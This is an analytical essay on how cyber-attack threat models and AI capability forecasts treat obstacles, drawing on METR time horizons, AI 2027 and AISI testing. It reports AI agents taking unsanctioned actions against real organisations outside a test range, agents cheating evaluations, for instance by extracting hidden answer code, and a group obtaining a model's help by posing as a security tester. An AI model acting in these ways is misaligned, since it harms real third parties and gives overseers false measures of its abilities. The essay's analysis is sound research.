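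A related weakness was still present in April 2026. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, sometimes for several days. The model produced credible leads but no complete working attack. OpenAI found that the main obstacle was judgement, such as deciding which leads deserved more work and which were harmless bugs. GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierCyber suggest that this obstacle has since shrunk, though Irregular's tests used different tasks.

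The campaign also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on failures in a range, because an AI system that can't finish an attack alone can still give a skilled group substantial uplift. No model had completed The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, so none of the models available to GTG-1002 in 2025 had done so, but the group still broke into some real organisations. It had people to make the difficult decisions, could move on from targets that resisted, and may not have needed to take over a whole network to get the information it wanted.

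The campaign provides only a rough estimate of how often such attacks succeed. If the group broke into 3 of exactly 30 organisations, its success rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%. That rate would reflect the difficulty of getting into the network, which AISI's range leaves out. The estimate also comes from a single state-sponsored group using now-outdated models. Anthropic did not name the targets, so outsiders can't check its account against the victims' records.

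Anthropic ended GTG-1002's access after detecting the campaign. Threat models may omit this failure condition too. Murray and colleagues, for example, assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. GTG-1002 got Claude to help by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences, but it could not stop Anthropic from monitoring its use of the system. A group running a downloaded model on its own computers would not have this problem. AISI found that the best open models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, so the assumption of full access is more realistic for slightly older abilities than for the newest ones.

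### When agents act outside the test

People who run cyber ranges normally assume that the attack stays inside them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this assumption had failed during a routine test in the summer of 2026. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI describes their behaviour as sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

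*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that block cyber misuse. Confining the tests to the practice target therefore depended on the agents keeping to their task, and this condition failed. AISI reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope.

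The incident is a real case that a grid of actors, targets and vectors leaves out, because no person intended the attack. It also means that a test score may not measure what the testers think, because an agent that can use people and computers outside the range has routes that the designers did not include. Its success would then be weaker evidence that it can attack the simulated company.

Agents can also cheat without leaving the test environment. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent reaches the goal through a flaw in the test, counting the run as a successful attack overstates the agent's ability, because a real company would not have the same flaw. Testers therefore have to examine how an agent succeeded before they use its score in a threat model.

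AISI announced changes to the security of its tests on 1 October and said it had more work to do. The changes could affect later scores. If AISI removed internet access from a test that had previously allowed it, a more capable new model might score lower than an old one because it had fewer resources.

### Checking models against yearly damage

Murray and colleagues express risk as expected damage per year, so actual damage could in principle prove a model wrong. If a model implied that AI was already adding $2 trillion a year to the cost of cyber crime, but reliable measurements showed a total cost of $500 billion, its estimate would clearly be too high.

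The available measurements are much less precise than that. Anterola and colleagues use an early 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who put worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose the damage without AI would be $400 billion. If one model has AI adding $50 billion and another has it adding $500 billion, the totals are $450 billion and $900 billion. Both lie within the interval, although the second model's effect is ten times as large.

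Reported losses are easier to count but cover much less. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with total losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat this total as a lower limit because it is only about 3% of the worldwide estimate. Reported losses can also rise because more people report crimes. If the share of losses reported rose from 3% to 4.5%, reported losses would increase by half even if actual losses stayed the same.

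The $500 billion damage estimate includes spending on defence, so it could rise because companies are afraid of AI, even in a year when attackers steal less. It excludes stolen intellectual property and harm to reputations, so a successful espionage campaign like GTG-1002's might hardly affect it. That would make the estimate a poor test of SaferAI's espionage scenario.

Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attacks and other inputs partly to fit the estimated worldwide total, so their model's match with that total isn't strong evidence for the model and can't confirm their choices. As with biological attacks, the same total could also result from many attempts with a low chance of success or fewer attempts with a high one.

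Comparing damage from one year to the next could remove some of these problems if researchers measured it the same way each time, because errors that stayed the same would largely cancel out. But if each survey also had an independent error of 20%, the difference between two equally large totals would have an error of about 28% of either total, so a 10% increase caused by AI would be very hard to detect. Researchers would also have to separate that increase from the effects of changes in defences, the number of criminals and the value of what people keep online.

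A risk model's assumptions can make it hard to refute. SaferAI's models leave out safeguards and new defences, so if damage stayed flat, its researchers could reasonably say that these had prevented the predicted increase. To make the prediction testable, they would need to state in advance how much access and defence they expected, and what level of damage would count against the model.

Records of individual attacks could test a model more precisely. Suppose a model predicts that AI will raise a gang's chance of taking over a company's network from 8% to 12%. A security company would need about 880 recorded attempts from before the increase and 880 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some companies may see that many cases, but they would also have to record the attempts that failed. If they learn only about attacks serious enough for a victim to ask for help,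 the measured success rate will be too high in both periods, and a shift in the kinds of victims who ask for help could look like an effect of AI.

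## Obstacles in forecasts of AI capability

AI capability forecasters also have to account for obstacles, but they learn how accurate they were sooner than people who model attacks, because developers release new AI systems every few months. Forecasters use three main procedures: extending a past trend, adding a delay for each obstacle they can name, and multiplying the probabilities of everything the advance requires. Extending trends and adding delays have given median dates between 2027 and 2032 for AI systems that can replace the best programmers at an AI company. Multiplying probabilities gave a 0.4% chance that AI could replace nearly all human labour by 2043. Replacing nearly all labour is a much harder goal, but part of the difference comes from how the forecasters treated obstacles.

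### Extending a trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to AI agents and, in most cases, to skilled people. They define a task's length as the time people take to complete it, which ranged from about a second to 30 hours. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. To find it, they fit this curve to the agent's successes and failures:

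P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 0.5. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons for an 80% chance of success were four to six times shorter, so o3 had that chance only on tasks of roughly 20 to 30 minutes.

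Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, since 2019. Going from 110 minutes to a month of work, which they count as 167 hours, takes

log₂(167 × 60 / 110) ≈ 6.5 doublings

At seven months each, that takes just under four years and gives a date in early 2029. Their own central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

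This calculation doesn't list any obstacles. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon kept doubling even though developers had trouble getting chips and abandoned many ideas that didn't work. The seven-month doubling time already reflects those setbacks and the ways developers got around them. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds a year for "difficulty getting chips" may be counting the same obstacle twice.

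The trend gives no information about obstacles that nobody met in those years, or that grow faster than they used to. Kwa and colleagues mention that growth in computing power could slow, and that training agents for long tasks or automating AI research could speed up progress. Their two-year interval doesn't account for these possible changes in pace, or for whether the tasks resemble real work. They attribute most of their uncertainty to these two omissions, so the interval is much too narrow to use as a forecast.

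### How far the tasks resemble real work

A program scores every task in METR's suite. The tasks don't involve other agents, rarely penalize a single mistake, seldom limit resources and take place in settings that change only when the agent changes them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. AI could therefore improve faster on these tasks than on work that only a person can judge.

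To look for this effect, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. If messiness divides every horizon by ten, real work lags the benchmark by a constant 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months. If it instead lengthens the doubling time from seven months to ten, the 6.5 doublings take 65 months instead of 46, and the lag keeps growing for longer tasks. The similar rates of improvement favour a constant lag, although even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring.

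A task's length also depends on whom the researchers time. On a few real problems from Kwa and colleagues' own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times, so a horizon of 110 minutes might correspond to 6 to 22 minutes of work by someone who knows the project well.

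Work that passes automatic tests may still be unacceptable. In later work, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. Some changes broke other code, ignored the project's conventions or didn't really fix the problem. If maintainers reject half of the passing work at every task length, an agent that passes 80% of the time produces acceptable work only 40% of the time. A forecaster interested in acceptable work would then need a horizon several times shorter than the published one.

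*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) questions whether equal multiples of the horizon represent equal progress. This statistical reanalysis uses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty generally rises with the time people need, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason to assume that tasks longer than those in the suite will follow the same pattern. If difficulty rose steeply somewhere beyond 30 hours, the horizon would grow more slowly there, and the present tasks couldn't be used to predict the slowdown.

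The reanalysis also shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what happens when an agent retries a task. If an agent's attempts at the same task were independent, they would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%, so an agent that fails a task is likely to fail it again.

### When an agent cheats

Someone has to decide what counts as a success before forecasters can extend a trend. METR (2026) faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

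METR usually counts runs in which the agent cheats as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and dropping them gives 71. To see why these results differ, suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeds honestly in six, fails in eight and cheats in six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% (6 out of 14) if the testers drop those runs. The agent's horizon is longer than 16 hours only if cheating counts as success.

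The choice can change a forecast by more than the choice between two well-supported growth rates. The table extends each figure from late June 2026 to a one-month horizon, using the long-run doubling time of 207 days and the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | One-month horizon at 207 days per doubling | One-month horizon at 143 days per doubling |
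|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | September 2028 | January 2028 |
| Runs dropped | 71 hours | March 2027 | December 2026 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Already passed | Already passed |

None of the three treatments is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure suits a forecast of honest work but may understate what the agent could have done if it had tried to solve the problem. Counting it as success overstates the agent's ability to do the intended work, though finding a hidden answer by breaking into the test environment is a skill that matters in a threat model of cyber attacks. Dropping the runs that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the 95% interval for the result extends from 13 to 11,400 hours.

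METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Adding a delay for each gap

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes how AI might overtake people within a few years. Its supporting *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, and adds explicit delays for the differences between benchmarks and real work. Such a system could do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer.

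They start from the date when AI systems will reach a very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. They expected this around 2026. They then list what such a system would still be unable to do and estimate how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The figures below are medians.

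| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Greater speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
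| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecast includes a term for gaps that nobody listed, which Lifland and Jurkovic call "unknown unknowns". It makes up about 13% of Lifland's sum, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. These shares are based on medians, and the term's effect could be larger. Lifland's 80% interval runs from 1 to 30 months, and the mean of his distribution is about 13 months, more than twice its median. The calendar delay would be shorter than these sums because the forecast also assumes that improving AI systems speed up research.

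It is hard to tell whether the term for unlisted gaps is large enough. One critic argues that this kind of forecast has a poor record, because people misjudge which abilities a job requires and discover more gaps after AI systems close the first ones. A forecaster could test that claim on older benchmarks by listing the gaps people expected at the time and comparing the predicted delay with the actual one. If unlisted gaps typically accounted for half the delay, a share of 9% or 13% would be much too small.

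The term also can only lengthen the delay, because every gap adds some time, even if very little. An unlisted route cannot make the total negative or cancel part of another gap. Suppose a new training method taught agents both to manage large codebases and to work without tests. A forecaster could represent this by making those two delays small and closely linked, but only after thinking of the method. Lifland and Jurkovic partly cover this possibility by assuming that the gaps are correlated.

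The forecast deliberately excludes some obstacles by assuming no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supplies and no slowdown imposed by governments or companies. These assumptions are reasonable to state, but not all the events they exclude are remote. Nguyen and Fithian note that the prospect of slowing AI development was front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic also gave broader forecasts that adjust for factors outside their models. Lifland's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Jurkovic's from 2027 to 2028 and FutureSearch's from 2032 to 2033.

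### How a growth curve can hide an obstacle

Lifland and Jurkovic made a second forecast, which extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. An analyst can account for an omitted obstacle in this forecast by requiring a longer horizon. Jurkovic thought a horizon of 1.5 months on METR's kind of task would be enough. Lifland, who expected a larger difference between those tasks and real work, chose 10 years.

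The forecast starts in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Reaching a horizon of 1.5 months takes about 10 doublings, and reaching Lifland's stricter requirement of 10 years takes about 16. If the doubling time stays constant, the stricter requirement raises the total from about 45 months to 73.

But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a faster kind of growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for any number of doublings, however large, is then less than

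4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, meeting the 1.5-month requirement takes about 29 months and meeting the 10-year requirement takes about 37, so the same obstacle now adds only eight months. Even an infinite horizon would be reached by the end of 2028. These calculations leave out the forecast's other adjustments, such as the time needed to make the system cheaper, but they show that a reader can't judge how cautious a forecast is from its list of obstacles alone, because the assumed growth curve may remove most of the delay those obstacles would otherwise add.

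Two arguments support such a curve. Someone who can manage a two-month project may need little extra skill to manage a four-month one, and horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. The argument against it is that a few years of data can't distinguish a permanent acceleration from a temporary one. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after criticism. His median moved from 2027 to 2029 using the time-horizon method, and from 2028 to 2030 using the list of gaps.

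The same group replaced both methods in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. A significant part of the change comes from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before then. The new model relates time horizons to the computing power and research that go into training, but its forecast still depends on the shape of the growth curve. One critic reported that if each doubling of the time horizon is as hard as the one before, the model predicts no automated coder until 2042.

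A 2026 update combines three ways of predicting when the automated coder will arrive, and each forecaster chooses how much weight to give them. One is a simple model that starts from observed uplift. This has an advantage over listing gaps, because any obstacle that makes AI less useful in practice should already have lowered the measured uplift, even if nobody has identified the obstacle. But the method depends on good measurement, and it can't account for obstacles that appear only when people try to remove the human programmer completely. The group states that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecast doesn't account for a deliberate slowdown.

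### Multiplying ten requirements

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all human work quickly and cheaply. They listed ten requirements and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

| Requirement by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people do | 40% |
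| Running a system costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots are available in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Delays that AI itself causes don't prevent it | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't prevent it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the ten requirements gives about 0.4%. The first five give about 1%, and the last five reduce that by nearly two thirds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a total above 10% would require probabilities that feel unreasonably high. They are judging all ten probabilities at once. If all ten were equal, each would have to be 0.58 to give 0.4% and 0.79 to give 10%, and a person could easily find either figure reasonable for a single requirement. Critics therefore cite the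 estimate as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

A more specific criticism is that progress in one area can make up for slow progress in another. For example, very efficient algorithms would reduce both the cost of running AI and the number of chips the world needs. One critic compared the estimate to asking whether the sum of five independent, normally distributed quantities will be above its average. The chance is 1 in 2, but requiring each of the five to be above its own average gives 1 in 32. The critic also suggested a different route to robots, in which AI systems first automate research and then help design the machines.

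Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities are conditional, and that they would have given some requirements much lower probabilities if they had considered them separately. They also allowed better software to compensate for weaker hardware within the cost requirement, and the critic conceded having been partly unfair on that point. But conditional probabilities only account for dependence between the requirements. If AI doesn't need one of the ten, such as enormous growth in chip production, that requirement's probability shouldn't be in the product.

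Another dispute concerns the last five requirements. A critic argued that if the technology arrives by 2043 against odds of 100 to 1, it will probably arrive only just in time, leaving few years for a war or depression to interfere. The reply was that such events would delay the technology's arrival. This makes sense if the first five probabilities describe a world without wars, depressions or new regulation. But if the 60% estimate for algorithms already reflects how often ambitious projects run late for any reason, the later factors count some of those delays again.

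The estimate multiplies the probabilities of ten listed requirements, so it leaves out anything not on the list. A reader who wants to improve it could still start by asking which of the ten requirements AI could do without, since removing the cost requirement alone would raise the total from 0.4% to 2.5%.

### Obstacles that appear in real work

Early in 2025, METR ran a trial to test whether AI systems with good benchmark scores were also useful. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

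The tools are now more than a year old, but the result is still a clear example of omitted obstacles. The developers already knew their code, so the AI had less to offer them, and they had to check and correct its work to meet the projects' standards. Benchmarks don't measure the time people spend checking AI output. The developers' estimates are also a reason for caution about surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them.

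METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Developers from the first trial worked about 18% faster with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits worked about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR also considered the data unreliable because many developers refused to do certain tasks without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the follow-up understated the benefit. The obstacle that slowed the first group had apparently shrunk, but METR could no longer measure by how much.

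Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for obstacles in research itself. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose findings the agents couldn't look up, and asked researchers who had written the papers to review the results. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 of model use and computers for experiments.

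The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier work, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The logs show that both agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When other AI systems criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. Another attempt at one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had nearly all of the same problems.

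Two rejections are too few to estimate the agents' success rate precisely. With no successes in two trials, the 95% upper limit on their chance of producing an acceptable paper is 78%. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The repeated failures in the logs are stronger evidence than the two rejections, because the agents kept making the same mistakes even after instructions and reviews that should have helped.

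These results affect some forecasts more than others. Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder by its ability to carry out experiments, not to choose them, so their forecast roughly implies that earlier agents will manage the engineering but lack judgement. The failures count against their further guess that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research judgement of a typical researcher at a leading company, and against any forecast that treats coding ability as the only bottleneck in AI research. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a measurable score, which agents already do well.

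### Capability and use

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly. They distinguish inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both from the time people and organisations take to adopt the products and adjust to them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or professionals demand evidence of safety.

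Most of these are obstacles to use, and a forecast of capability shouldn't include them. If an AI system can read medical scans reliably in 2028 but hospitals don't adopt it until 2038, a forecast of 2028 for the capability was correct. A forecast of its effect on employment would need to include the ten-year delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine obstacles to capability with obstacles to use when they multiply the chance of inventing algorithms by the chance of building enough robots. This is appropriate for their question, but it makes their 0.4% a poor guide to when AI will be able to do any particular kind of work.

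Slow adoption can still hold back capability indirectly, because developers learn from how customers use their products and partly fund larger training runs with revenue. If hospitals won't use an AI system, its developer may never get the evidence it needs to correct the system's rarer mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmark scores measure the abilities that matter in a profession, which is an objection to capability forecasts themselves.

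Slow adoption is a much weaker reason to expect delays in threat models. A hospital may need years to approve a new tool, while a criminal gang needs no approval and can tolerate many failures. An AI company that automates its own research also faces fewer barriers than most employers, because its staff build the tools and can use them immediately. An analyst who assumes that either will adopt AI as slowly as ordinary businesses could expect the danger years later than it arrives.

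### Scoring the forecasts

The *AI 2027* team first judged that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario, and later revised this to closer to 75%. Their mid-2026 update gives a range of 70% to 90%. An event that the scenario placed 24 months after its start would occur after about 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace, 32 months at 75% and 27 months at 90%.

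This score measures how quickly measurable signs of progress appeared in the first part of the scenario. The writers scored the scenario themselves, and the result depends on which signs they included and how they weighted them. It doesn't yet test the gaps between benchmarks and real work or the allowance for unlisted gaps, because those matter mostly later in the scenario. The scenario also predicts that AI will accelerate research. If that acceleration failed to appear, the pace would soon fall below the 75% measured so far, even if the early predictions had been accurate.

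In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and experienced forecasters, reported an error in the opposite direction. Recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks leave out most of the obstacles of real work, so an expert could be too cautious about benchmark scores and still be right about when AI will change employment. The two findings are also compatible, because progress can be slower than an aggressive scenario and faster than a panel's median prediction.

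The twelve people whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed before their experiments made both kinds of error. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. The group's median estimate of the chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance was 30%, and both papers fell well short. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. The group overestimated the obstacles in engineering and was closer to the truth about judgement, so a single score for "optimism" wouldn't show what it got right.

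Time horizons offer another test of the trend. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, doubling every 207 days gives a horizon of about 8 hours by late June 2026, and doubling every 143 days gives about 15 hours. METR's standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours that includes both predictions. METR also changed its set of tasks in the meantime. The result fits continued exponential growth but can't show whether the faster rate has lasted.

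In early 2026, a forecaster who now works at METR gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. About a month later, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Judged only by the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, her prediction would look too high if METR counts cheating as failure and too low if it drops the runs with cheating. A forecaster who wants a fair score therefore has to state in advance which tasks will be used and how cheating will be counted.
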